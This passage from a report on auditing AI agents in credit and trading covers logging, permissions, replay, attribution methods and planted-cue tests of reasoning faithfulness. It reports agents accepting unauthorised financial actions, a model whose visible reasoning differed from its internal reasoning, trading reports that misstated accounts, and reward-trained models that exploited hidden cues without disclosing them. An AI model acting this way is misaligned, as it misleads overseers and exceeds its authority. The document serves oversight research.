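| Prompt and memory | Full instructions, tool descriptions and stored notes | A changed instruction, or a belief left over from earlier work |
| Tool calls | Name, values sent, values returned, errors and retries | A check that never ran, or a score that never arrived |
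| Permissions | The rule or approval that allowed each action | An action beyond the agent's authority |
| Output | The decision and the notice as sent | A difference between the draft and what the customer received |
| Human changes | Who approved, edited or overrode what, and when | An approval that came after the action |

Memory is easy to overlook when recording what an agent did, as Ren and colleagues show with an invented trade in Nvidia shares. On day 1 the agent reads an altered headline and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and orders another 1,000 on day 5, and a loss on day 9 starts a review. A log of the day 5 order would show an ordinary purchase by an agent that had received no false news that day. The reviewer can trace the order back to the headline only if the record also shows when the belief entered the agent's memory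 and which later orders used it. The broker filled only 800 shares of the second order, but the agent's books list 3,000 shares in total, so the reviewer needs the broker's statement to find the true holding of 2,800.

Permissions should have their own field because an instruction in a prompt doesn't reliably stop an agent from taking unauthorised actions. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment with 36 attempts to make an agent take unauthorised financial actions. An agent without special controls accepted all 36, and an agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. In another design, the agent could only propose an action, and separate software checked the proposal and issued a one-time permission for that exact trade. This design accepted none of the 36 and still passed all eight legitimate requests, although the test was small. It also produces a record of authority that doesn't depend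 on what the language model wrote.

The law partly determines how long to keep all this. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, the date Zhao gives for that category of use. American broker-dealers that keep electronic records must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate the original of an altered record. Ren and colleagues note that neither rule settles whether an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning are records that a firm must keep. A requirement should therefore list them.

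### Who writes the log

A log can pass the usual checks and still omit actions. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, tested this with 48 runs of agents that reconciled figures from invented accounts. After each run, he removed either the first tool call or all the tool calls from the record, then checked what remained. Repeated runs of each case still agreed perfectly, because the same calls were missing from all of them. Every damaged record also passed a format check. A check for required tool names caught only half of them, because the other half came from cases that didn't require any tools. The only check that caught them all compared each record with a second one, made separately by the software that ran the tools.

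Zhao makes the same distinction between integrity and completeness. Digital signatures and hash chains, in which each entry carries a code computed from the one before, can show that nobody altered an entry, but not that the system wrote an entry for every action. To establish that, an auditor needs a second record from another source that every relevant action must pass through, and has to check that each action in either record also appears in the other.

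A lender may already have such records. Credit bureaus and income-verification companies normally count the requests they answer, if only for billing. If the agent's log shows 1,000 income checks in March and the vendor's records show 940, 60 need an explanation. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes a more formal version in which the service that receives a call signs a receipt for it. The receipt holds the type of action, the time, the result status and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short code that changes if the content does, so without containing the credit report, the receipt can prove that the lender's saved copy is the one the bureau sent. But if the lender loses the report, it can't recover the text from the hash, and a validator needs that text to find out why the debt figure changed.

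### When the provider withholds the reasoning

The reasoning trace is the one part of the record that a firm may be unable to obtain. Kim and colleagues built LEDGER on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the transcripts they captured contain "reasoning summaries when present" instead of the full reasoning. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* argues that a receipt should never expose the chain of thought. It would record only events such as the user requesting high effort or the model running out of its budget.

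If a summary of a model's reasoning doesn't mention an applicant's postcode, a reviewer can't tell whether the model never wrote about it or the summary left it out. Any test of faithfulness then applies to the summary, so a poor result could come from either the summary or the reasoning it summarizes. Ren and colleagues mention a contest in which language models traded cryptocurrency with real money, where one test found that a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning.

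Firms that use some hosted models may therefore be unable to meet a requirement to "retain the full reasoning trace". A better rule would require the firm to record whether it received the full text, a summary or nothing, and to confirm this in the provider's documentation for the exact model and settings it uses, since providers can change what they return. A firm that needs the full text can run an open-weight model on its own servers and save every token the model generates.

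### Replay

With a good record, a validator can try to replay a decision. Replaying can mean reloading the saved record and checking that its contents are consistent, without running the model, or it can mean running the agent again on the same case and comparing the results. A requirement has to specify which one, because only the check on the saved record can be expected to give the same answer every time.

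The tester also has to decide whether the agent's tools return live or saved data in a rerun. If the agent fetches a live credit report, the result may differ only because the applicant has since paid off a debt. Using saved responses avoids this, but Khatchadourian points out that the agent may make a tool call it didn't make before, for which there is no saved response. The tester needs a rule for such calls in advance.

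Random sampling can change the outcome even when everything else is fixed. Suppose an agent refuses a borderline application in 90% of runs and approves it in the rest. Khatchadourian calculates the chance that all runs agree as 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%, for three runs and about 43% for eight. The same agent is less likely to pass a test with more runs, so a requirement that decisions "must replay identically" means little unless it specifies the number of runs.

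When an agent handles the same case repeatedly, its path to a decision varies more than the decision itself. In July 2026 Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 invented cases, half of them suspicious transactions and half errors in financial data. For each case he measured the share of runs that matched the most common result, so the lowest possible score was one third.

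| Model | Same decision | Same tools in the same order | Same tools, inputs and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

Some of this variation is harmless, such as different wording in a message to a human reviewer, but some of it changes the evidence. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always escalated the problem. But in one run it used an unusual phrase to search for earlier fixes and found nothing, while in the other two it found a record of 50 similar cases. An explanation that cited those cases would have been accurate for two runs and false for the third.

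Replay can work better in a narrower system. Khatchadourian also ran two smaller models locally, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, on a fixed task that always required the same four lookups. In every case with usable records, all eight runs repeated exactly. A lender that values replay could therefore give the agent less freedom.

Vendor updates are a different obstacle, because repeating the run doesn't average them out. Ren and colleagues warn that vendors update hosted models, so a firm may not be running the version it validated. A model name may also point to the newest version, and the service may send a request to a backup model when the usual one is busy. If the record includes the version that answered, a validator can at least attribute a changed result to the update. Once the vendor retires the old version, nobody outside the vendor can rerun it, so validators have only the saved record.

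### Measuring the record

Three measures cover most of what a record can show. The first is the share of actions logged:

*share logged = actions found in both the log and an independent record ÷ all actions in the independent record*

If the credit bureau answered 1,000 requests and the log contains 985 of them, the share logged is 98.5%. The firm should also count log entries with no matching record at the bureau, because they may be calls that failed or never happened. *Auditable Agents* (2026) also measures the quality of each entry by the share of required fields that an auditor can recover. An entry that includes the tool's name but not the values sent would count as logged but score poorly.

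The next measure is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Khatchadourian defines it for a single output:

*share supported = checkable claims that the run's own evidence supports ÷ all checkable claims*

If an output contains no checkable claims, the firm should report that instead of awarding a perfect score. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial agents, counts a claim as supported only if tool results, retrieved text or calculations based on them support every material part of it. The model's own reasoning doesn't count as support. Under this rule, "I have verified the applicant's income" fails unless the income tool returned a result. The car-loan notice contains two claims, that the applicant's debts are high for their income and that the lender refused the loan for that reason. The debt ratio supports the first claim, but if the scoring tool returned only the number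 40, no tool output supports the second.

The last measure compares stated intentions with calls. It needs two ratios, because an agent can fail to do what it announced or do things it never mentioned:

*intentions carried out = stated intentions that match a call ÷ all stated intentions*

*calls announced = calls that match a stated intention ÷ all calls*

*AlphaQuanter* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from a stock-trading agent before training. The agent wrote that it would gather market data for Google, then requested market data and two moving averages, and decided to sell. It carried out its one stated intention (100%) but announced only one of its three requests (33%).

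The second and third measures require judging whether a claim matches a tool result, and automated judges make mistakes. *FinVerify* (2026) combines a language model with fixed checks to accept a claim, reject it or abstain. On answers from multi-step agents, it raised the share of accepted claims that were correct from 56.4% to 76.7%, while giving a verdict on 81.2% of cases.

A claim can also have a genuine citation that belongs to something else. To address this, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, use hashes to link the exact words of a claim, the passage that supports it, the version of the source and the sequence of events that produced the claim. They made 1,280 swaps, such as attaching a receipt from one run to a claim from another, and their check detected 1,275. A system that kept citations and logs separately detected only 18% of the swaps that moved a claim,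 and adding a shared run number raised this to 23%.

The receipts show that a passage belongs to a claim, but a separate test must check whether the passage supports it. In a sample of 384 pairs, a simple test that looked for shared words accepted 32% of unsupported claims. A stricter test that also looked for conflicts accepted 7%. Hu and colleagues used general question-answering tasks, and they assume that the software writing the log is trustworthy, which a lender would have to establish separately.

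### How well trading agents' records hold up

Deng and colleagues had three raters with PhD-level training evaluate the traces of trading agents. For each of 50 inputs, the raters scored the output of three systems: a team of agents that debate, a single agent, and AlphaQuanter, which is the same single agent after reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). They scored each output from 0 to 2 on alignment (whether stated intentions matched tool calls), grounding (whether tool results supported up to two key claims), and conciseness (whether the trace avoided redundancy). Agreement between the raters was fairly good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

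| System | Alignment | Grounding | Conciseness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team of agents | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.03 | 1.157 |
| Single agent | 1.38 | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.293 |
| AlphaQuanter | 1.70 | 1.28 | 1.68 | 1.557 |

The raters compared the trace with the tool calls and results, so what Deng and colleagues call a faithfulness analysis measures whether the record is consistent. Conciseness concerns readability, while grounding matters most to an examiner. Grounding accounts for only about an eighth of the trained agent's overall gain over the untrained one. AlphaQuanter became much better at announcing its calls and keeping its traces short, but only slightly better at making claims the data supported.

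AlphaQuanter's own worked example contains such an error. On 16 May 2025 the agent checked a momentum indicator for Microsoft shares. The tool returned values that rose from 71.99 to 76.99 over the period, but the agent wrote that the indicator had been "trending slightly lower" and used this to suggest that selling pressure was increasing. A reviewer could catch the mistake from the log alone, but the trace reads smoothly enough that a reviewer who didn't compare the numbers would probably miss it.

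Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AStockArena*, carried out a larger audit. They gave 13 language models simulated accounts of one million yuan each and let them trade ten Chinese stocks at live prices from March to June 2026. For each trade they compared the agent's report, its order, the response to the order and the actual change in the account. Two annotators with finance backgrounds then checked whether the stated reasons misused their sources, whether they overlooked important facts available at the time, whether the agent described its own account correctly, and whether each trade made sense in light of the last one. The gap rate is the share of trading points, meaning decision windows with at least one audited trade, at which a check failed or the records couldn't settle it:

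*gap rate = 100 × trading points with at least one gap ÷ all trading points*

Of 1,070 trading points, 781 (73%) had at least one gap, and rates for individual models ranged from 52.2% to 91.2%. Evidence gaps were far more common than execution gaps, which are problems with the record of the trade itself. Claude Opus 4.5, which earned the highest return (10.84%), had evidence gaps at 65.0% of its trading points and execution gaps at 2.4%. Good returns therefore don't indicate that an agent's reasons will pass an audit.

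One model, Qwen3 235B, submitted a valid report at every trading point, but a quarter of those reports did not match what had happened in the account. The model would still have fully complied with a rule that only requires a report for each decision.

The check for overlooked facts also catches omissions that the share of claims supported misses. An agent can score 100% on that measure by making one safe claim and leaving out everything inconvenient, much as the car-loan notice cites the debt ratio and omits the deposit. Liu and colleagues avoided this by using a list of key facts drawn from the available material without reference to the agent's report. Deciding which facts are key takes judgment, so another team might get a different gap rate. A lender's tester can rely less on judgment, because the scoring model lets them calculate which facts lowered the score.

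### Why a complete log doesn't settle why

If the car lender's log matches the bureau's records, every claim in the notice has a receipt, and the permissions are in order, an examiner can establish that the agent had the applicant's debt ratio before it wrote the notice. *From Evidence to Action* uses this standard, asking whether the evidence for an action was available beforehand, and acknowledges that the record doesn't establish "what the model internally relied on". *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), which traces an agent's action back to earlier items in its history, states the same limit on its results.

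The limit matters less where ordinary code makes the decision. If a fixed rule refuses every application that scores below 55, the log entry "score: 40" and a copy of the rule together explain the refusal completely. A lender can therefore leave itself less to explain by moving decisions from the language model into code.

The difficulty remains for any choice that the language model makes itself, such as refusing an applicant over their bank statements despite a passing score. An agent that refused because of an overdraft could leave the same log as one that refused because of the applicant's postcode, including the same sentence about the overdraft. Only rerunning the case with a different postcode could tell the two agents apart.

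## Measuring which inputs drove the decision

Lenders already rerun cases with altered facts to explain their scoring models. This usually produces an attribution, a number for each input's share of the model's output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by two British regulators in which financial firms reported using two attribution methods, feature importance and SHAP, more than any others. SHAP values can be calculated exactly when a model has few inputs, but they depend on whom the applicant is compared with, which the lender has to choose. The same methods work on a language model but take more computation, and the model's own account of what it used often disagrees with the measurements.

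### Dividing the 20 points

SHAP takes its name from Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In a scoring model the members are the facts about the applicant, and the winnings are the gap between this applicant's score and someone else's. Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, a Bank of Spain working paper, give the formula for the value of one fact, *j*:

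*φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ p(S ∪ {j}) − p(S) ]*

*M* is the number of facts. The sum runs over every set *S* of facts that leaves out *j*, including the empty set. When the comparison is with a reference applicant, *p(S)* is the score of a case that takes the facts in *S* from this applicant and the rest from the reference. The second bracket is the change in score when *j* switches to this applicant's value. The first bracket weights that change by the share of all orderings in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *j*.

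The car loan has two facts and so two orderings, each with a weight of one half.

| Order of switching | Effect of debt ratio | Effect of deposit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio first | 60 to 45: −15 | 45 to 40: −5 | −20 |
| Deposit first | 50 to 40: −10 | 60 to 50: −10 | −20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −12.5 | −7.5 | −20 |

A simpler method replaces one fact at a time with the reference applicant's value. Giving this applicant the reference debt ratio raises the score from 40 to 50, and giving them the reference deposit raises it from 40 to 45. These effects total 15 points, 5 short of the 20-point gap between the applicants, because each fact lowers the score by less when the other has already lowered it. Starting instead from the reference applicant and substituting this applicant's facts one at a time gives effects of 15 points for debt and 10 for the deposit, which total 5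 points too many. Shapley's formula subtracts half of that excess from each effect, leaving 12.5 points for debt and 7.5 for the deposit.

The shared points are split this way because no other method has all four properties that Alonso and Carbó list. The values add up to the total, facts that contribute equally get equal values, a fact that never changes the output gets zero, and when two games are combined, each fact's value is the sum of its values in the separate games. These are reasonable rules for a fair division, but they don't show that 2.5 of the shared points really belong to the deposit.

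Each extra fact doubles the number of cases to score, so exact calculation soon takes a lot of computation. Two facts need four scores, as in the car-loan example, and 30 would need more than a billion. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) keeps the calculation exact by sorting an applicant's facts into six groups, which takes 64 evaluations for each reference applicant. However, the lender can't tell from a large value for the revolving-credit group whether to cite a high balance or a low limit. Most software approximates by sampling instead, and Alonso and Carbó warn that the explanation can change as the software draws more samples.

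### Choosing the reference applicant

Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with someone who barely passed, with a score of 56. This second reference applicant has debts almost as high but put down a very large deposit. (These numbers are also invented.)

| Debt ratio | Deposit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Second reference's | Second reference's | 56 |
| This applicant's | Second reference's | 52 |
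| Second reference's | This applicant's | 42 |
| This applicant's | This applicant's | 40 |

Now the debt ratio lowers the score by 4 or 2 points, depending on the order, and the deposit lowers it by 14 or 12. The Shapley values are −3 for the debt ratio and −13 for the deposit. The deposit has replaced the debt ratio as the main reason for the refusal, even though the applicant and the model are the same.

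American law leaves this choice largely to the lender. The official comments on Regulation B accept a comparison with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, a comparison with the average of all applicants, and other methods that give substantially similar results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes these as concrete benchmarks that still allow different ways of selecting reasons. The lender could also average over several references. With equal weight on the two above, the debt ratio gets −7.75 and the deposit −10.25, so the deposit still ranks first. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* cautions that the lender may have chosen unsuitable references even when the values add up perfectly. A rule that requires firms to report SHAP values should therefore also require them to choose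 their reference group in advance and record it.

### LIME and counterfactuals

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a decision without a reference applicant. It creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file and has the scoring model score each one. It then fits a simple formula to the scores, usually a weighted sum of the facts in the file, and counts the copies closest to the original more heavily. The weights in that formula are the attribution.

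LIME therefore describes how the score responds to small changes, which can differ greatly from what separates the applicant from approval. Suppose this applicant's debt ratio is 50%, the reference applicant's is 35%, and the score falls steeply as the ratio passes about 40% but hardly changes above that. If LIME tests only ratios between 47% and 53%, its results will show that debt barely matters, although lowering the ratio to 35% would add 10 points. LIME also reports how well its simple formula fits the model nearby, but this check would not expose the problem because the score is nearly flat in that range and a nearly flat line fits it well.

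To find a counterfactual, the lender sets a target outcome, here a score of at least 55, and decides which facts may change and in which direction. A credit history, for instance, can get longer within a year but not shorter. Software then searches for the smallest change that reaches the target. For the car loan, the software has to change both facts, because moving only one to its reference value doesn't reach the target. Partial improvements in both may be enough.

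"Smallest" needs a definition too, because the data don't establish whether cutting a debt ratio by five percentage points is a smaller change than adding €1,000 to a deposit. One file can have several correct counterfactuals. A validator can easily check each one by entering the changed facts and looking at the score, whereas no single run of the model can confirm that the deposit's share was 7.5 points.

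### From attributions to principal reasons

A lender turns attributions into a refusal notice by ranking the facts that lowered the score and translating the top ones into reason codes, the short standard phrases that applicants see. FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), a study of explanation tools for credit models, notes that the principal reasons may also include rules outside the model, such as a ban on lending to anyone with a recorded bankruptcy. SHAP can't find these rules because the model never applied them.

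The sign of each value matters as much as its size. Suppose another applicant's long employment raised the score by 9 points and their small deposit lowered it by 7.5. Some tools rank inputs by absolute size, so they would put the employment record first and might cite it as a reason for refusal, even though it helped the applicant.

Translating attributions into reason codes loses detail. Lenders often group related facts so that the reasons make sense to a reader, and FinRegLab asks how much information remains when a lender compresses hundreds or thousands of model inputs into four codes. Its study tested only the attributions, so the evidence on these tools does not cover the explanation the applicant reads.

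### Tests on refused card applicants

FinRegLab's study is still useful because it compared commercial and open-source tools on the same real applicants. It used 3,000 credit card applicants with a predicted chance of default above 10% and treated them all as refused. Five companies and four open-source set-ups each had to list four drivers of every refusal. The models ranged from a simple logistic regression to ensembles with hundreds of inputs.

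One test compared the refused applicant with the other applicant most similar on the four named facts. If those facts explain the refusal, the model should refuse both. The other test changed the four facts, in the applicant's favour where possible, and measured the change in predicted default. Both tests used four randomly chosen facts as a benchmark.

| How the tool chose the four facts | Complex models: neighbours accepted | Complex models: change in predicted default | Logistic regression: neighbours accepted | Logistic regression: change in predicted default |
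|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest harmful values | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

For complex models, SHAP did far better than LIME, as long as the tool ranked facts by how much they harmed the applicant. When tools ranked SHAP values by absolute size, the model accepted up to 24% of neighbours. The choice of method mattered much more than how a company had built its version.

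Even the best tool's four facts accounted for only a small part of each refusal. Changing them brought at most 15% of applicants below the 10% threshold in the complex models. FinRegLab attributes this partly to the many inputs, each with a small effect, and partly to correlation between them. In real life, a lower card balance also lowers the average balance and the share of the limit in use, but the test changed each fact by itself. Reasons that accurately describe the model may still not help an applicant.

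### Five limitations in practice

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of explanation techniques. The first is that an explanation may not accurately represent what the model did. LIME's results on the complex models are an example. Changing the facts that LIME identified as raising applicants' risk slightly increased their predicted risk on average, so for many of them LIME had identified the wrong facts or got the direction of their effect wrong.

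Explanations can also change drastically after a small change in the data. *On Machine Learning models explainability in the banking sector* (García-Céspedes, Alias-Carrascosa and Moreno, 2025) used a real credit risk database and found that a client's SHAP explanation could change considerably when only the other clients in the portfolio changed. Two banks that bought the same model could therefore give one person different reasons. This is the reference applicant problem again, with a whole portfolio as the reference. The study also found that the two main versions of SHAP gave very similar results even when facts were correlated, so the choice of software may matter less.

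*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared variable rankings across different models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest variables kept similar ranks, but those in the middle often moved a lot. If that holds elsewhere, the first reason on a notice deserves more trust than the fourth.

An explanation generalises poorly when it holds for one case or dataset but fails on a wider population. Restoring the deposit adds 5 points for the refused car-loan applicant, but 10 for applicants with low debts. A validator who applied the 5-point figure across the portfolio would underestimate the deposit's effect for those applicants by half.

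There is also no agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct. On FinRegLab's logistic regression, SHAP did better than LIME on the neighbour test but worse on the test that changed the facts, so a vendor of either tool could truthfully report that its tool had won.

Alonso and Carbó generated 250 artificial credit datasets so that they would know the true ranking of the facts by how informative they were. Each dataset had 45 to 100 facts per applicant and a default rate of 3% to 7%. They controlled how informative each fact was by adding noise, missing values and misplaced entries, and by varying how much its values for defaulters overlapped with those for everyone else. They then trained two models on each dataset and compared the true ranking with those from SHAP and from permutation importance, which shuffles one fact across applicants and measures how much accuracy the model loses.

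Their measure of agreement, rank-biased overlap, runs from 0 to 1. It averages the share of facts that two rankings have in common at each depth (the top one, the top two and so on), with more weight on the shallow depths. In the version below, the top ten facts carry about three quarters of the weight.

| Model | SHAP: average (range) | Permutation importance: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | 0.663 (0.337 to 0.867) | 0.564 (0.297 to 0.782) |
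| Deep neural network | 0.558 (0.322 to 0.727) | 0.555 (0.312 to 0.724) |

SHAP was clearly better for XGBoost, but for the neural network the difference was not statistically significant. The ranges matter more to a lender than the averages, because a tool that did well on one dataset could do badly on another. In one dataset with 76 facts, SHAP ranked the most important fact first but ranked the second and third most important facts 10th and 15th.

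These scores mix errors in SHAP with errors in the model. The true ranking reflects how much each fact matters in the data, whereas SHAP estimates how much it matters to the model. If the model failed to learn that a fact was important and gave it little weight, SHAP would be right to rank it low. A refusal notice would also have to follow the model, because Regulation B requires the reasons to reflect what the lender actually scored. Alonso and Carbó also acknowledge that their facts were almost uncorrelated, unlike those in real credit files. The approach would suit validators better if they built the scoring rule as well as the data, since they would then know exactly what the explanation should contain.

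The last limitation listed is that misleading explanations can look plausible. Suppose a scoring model takes 8 points from everyone in a certain postcode, and the lender compares each refused applicant with approved applicants from the same postcode. Swapping their postcodes doesn't change the score, so the postcode's Shapley value is exactly zero. The refusal notice will list debts and deposits but not the postcode, and the Shapley values will still add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of the comparison group. A validator can uncover this by repeating the calculation with approved applicants from other postcodes, but only if the lender discloses which applicants it used for comparison.

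### Language models that decide from a table

An agent may skip the scoring model and use a language model to assess the applicant's facts directly. Unlike a scoring model, a language model can also generate a list of which facts mattered, which a tester can compare with measurements. Li, Xu and Li (2025) made this comparison in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, using nine language models and 15 datasets, three of them about consumer credit. They prompted each model to act as a professional, such as a bank's credit risk analyst, predict an outcome for every row of a table, and rank all the columns by importance. Then they deleted one column at a time, ran the predictions again and ranked the columns by how much accuracy fell.

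Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree:

*ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ(rᵢ − sᵢ)² ÷ [m × (m² − 1)]*

Here *m* is the number of facts, and *rᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the positions of fact *i* in the stated and measured rankings. *ρ* is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. If a model swaps the first two of four facts and ranks the others correctly, the squared differences sum to 2 and *ρ* is 1 − 12 ÷ 60, or 0.8. With so few facts, even 0.8 could easily arise by chance (p = 0.2).

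Li and colleagues also compared the stated ranking with a third ranking based on how strongly each column is statistically related to the outcome in the data. Some of their results are below.

| Dataset | Model | Stated against measured use | Stated against patterns in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Adult Income | GPT-4.1 mini | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| Breast Cancer | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22 | 0.78 |
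| Pima Diabetes | GPT-4.1 mini | −0.10 | 0.91 |
| Pima Diabetes | DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 0.95 | −0.29 |

For diabetes, GPT-4.1 mini gave a ranking of inputs that fits the data very well and would probably convince a doctor, but it bears no relation to what changed the model's own predictions. DeepSeek-Llama-8B gave a ranking that matched what changed its predictions but did not fit the data. Across the 18 pairs of model and dataset in the main comparison, stated and measured use of the inputs agreed significantly in four, none of which involved credit.

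The experiment is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it appears from these numbers. The prompt asked for each column's importance "for predicting the target variable", which can reasonably be read as a question about the world and not about the model's own behaviour. On that reading, a ranking that closely fits the data is the correct answer. For some models the measured ranking was also mostly noise. On the income data, deleting any one column barely affected GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy, so there was little for its stated ranking to match. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much a column influences decisions. If deleting a column turns ten wrong refusals into approvals and ten right approvals into refusals, 20 people get a different decision and accuracy stays the same. Finally, seven of the nine models were small (8 billion parameters or fewer), and newer models may behave differently.

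A lender can adapt the test to avoid most of these problems. It would ask the model which facts decided a particular application, replace each fact in turn with a reference applicant's value, and count how often the decision changes. Calculating full Shapley values for six groups of facts, with 20 runs of each combination to average out random variation between runs, would take 1,280 runs per applicant and reference. That is practical for a sample of files but not for every application. Changing one fact at a time takes only 140 runs, including those on the unaltered file, but misses interactions between facts. Both versions cover only the facts the tester thought to vary. Tests that plant a cue and check whether the reasoning mentions it have the same weakness.

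### Dividing credit among agents

When several agents prepare a decision together, an examiner may want to know which agent was responsible for it. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (Pei, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applies Shapley values to three language-model agents that manage a portfolio of 13 crypto assets. One agent studies prices, one studies blockchain activity, and one studies economic conditions and sentiment. Every day they produce seven proposed portfolios: one from each agent, one from each pair after a debate, and one from all three. The system scores each of the seven sources by its past risk-adjusted returns, giving more weight to recent days. Shapley's formula converts the seven scores into credit for each agent, and agents with more credit get more weight in the final portfolio.

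This seems to work as a way of weighting agents. In a simulation over 1,037 days, with the proposals held fixed, it gave a better Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) than equal weights in all five runs. But Pei and colleagues also describe the system's record of each decision as a "five-layer causal trace" that shows how the inputs drive the reallocation. Good returns don't support that claim, and the credit scores can't either, because they measure each source's past performance.

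The published Sharpe ratios show that an agent's credit can differ widely from its influence. Adding the economic agent lowered every team's ratio, from 1.54 to 1.10 for the price agent alone, from 1.18 to 0.98 for the blockchain agent alone, and from 1.34 to 1.33 for the two together. Yet Shapley's formula, applied to these ratios, gives the economic agent a positive credit of 0.17, against 0.70 for the price agent and 0.46 for the blockchain agent. The credit is positive because the formula counts the economic agent's solo ratio of 0.83 as an improvement on a team with no members, which Pei and colleagues value at zero.

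Credit is also a poor guide to which agents shaped a particular day's portfolio. If the agent with the most credit proposes exactly what the others propose, removing it changes nothing that day. An agent with no credit can still influence the result through the debates, whose joint proposals supply roughly a fifth to a quarter of the portfolio before risk controls at the system's central settings. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are no longer pure Shapley values, because the system also adjusts them for market conditions.

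Part of the trace does explain the decision. Ordinary code combines the proposals and applies the risk controls, so anyone with the record can recalculate the final portfolio from the seven proposals. The trace does not explain the earlier step, where a language model turns a day's data into a proposal. To find out how much an item of data affected the decision, a tester would have to alter it, rerun the agent that used it and every debate that agent joins, and measure how much the final portfolio changes.

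## Testing whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the decision

Changing one fact in a case and running it again shows whether that fact affects the decision. The planted-cue test also checks whether the reasoning trace mentions the influence. A tester inserts a cue that should make no difference, such as a colleague's opinion, and finds the decisions it changed. The disclosure rate is the share of those decisions whose traces mention that the agent used the cue. Published rates vary widely with the model, the cue and how the cue reaches the model. They tend to be lower when the cue arrives in a tool's result than when a user states it. This is a problem for lenders because most of what a loan agent reads comes from tools.

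### The procedure, with 200 applications

The test has five steps:

1. Run each case without the cue and record the decision.
2. Add the cue, change nothing else, and run the case again.
3. Keep the cases in which the decision moved towards the cue.
4. Run the original cases a second time without the cue, and subtract the number of decisions that move the same way by chance.
5. Read the traces of the cases kept, and count those that say the agent used the cue.

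*disclosure rate = changed decisions whose trace says the cue was used ÷ all decisions the cue changed*

Suppose a lender tests its car-loan agent on 200 invented applications. The cue is a note on the file saying that a colleague expects a refusal, and the lender's policy tells the agent to ignore such notes. When the note is added, the agent refuses 40 applications that it had approved without it. The note appears as a factor against the applicant in the reasoning traces for 10 of those 40 applications, so the disclosure rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

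Now suppose that rerunning the applications without the note also turns 8 approvals into refusals. About 8 of the 40 changes would then probably have happened anyway, which leaves about 32 that the note caused, but the tester doesn't know which ones. If none of the 8 chance refusals has a trace that cites the note, the disclosure rate is 10 ÷ 32, or 31%. If all 8 do, only 2 of the 32 refusals caused by the note have traces that cite it, and the rate is 6%. The higher figure is more likely, but the lower one is still possible because a model can cite a note that made no difference. Running each application 20 times with the note and 20 times without it would show which applications the note affects.

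The sample is also small. Even if chance changes were not a problem, 10 disclosures in 40 cases would be compatible with a true disclosure rate of about 14% to 40%. If the plain rerun had changed 35 decisions instead of 8, the test would have shown almost nothing about disclosure.

A disclosure rate doesn't show how often the cue changes the decision. In this example, 30 of the 200 applications (15%) became refusals without any mention of the note. Another agent might follow the note in only 4 cases and mention it in one. It would have the same disclosure rate of 25%, but only 3 undisclosed changes (1.5%). A lender should report both the disclosure rate and the percentage of all applications with undisclosed changes.

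The tester also has to decide what counts as disclosing that the cue was used. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a language model to read the traces and apply a strict rule. A trace passes only if it names the cue and connects it to the answer, with wording such as "so I'll lean toward", and doubtful cases fail. Under this rule, "there is a colleague's note on file" would not count as disclosure. Classifiers can still disagree considerably about the same traces, so a disclosure rate means little unless it is reported with the rule and classifier used.

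### Results from multiple-choice questions

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they planted cues such as a pattern in where the correct answers to example questions appeared, or an answer attributed to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned the cues.

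In 2025 Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long trace before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. Further training on hard mathematics and coding problems raised Claude's rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a cue pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios their traces mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time. Both reasoning models are now old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. The reward experiment is still a warning to firms that train an agent on results alone, such as trading profit, because the agent may learn a shortcut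 that its traces don't reveal.

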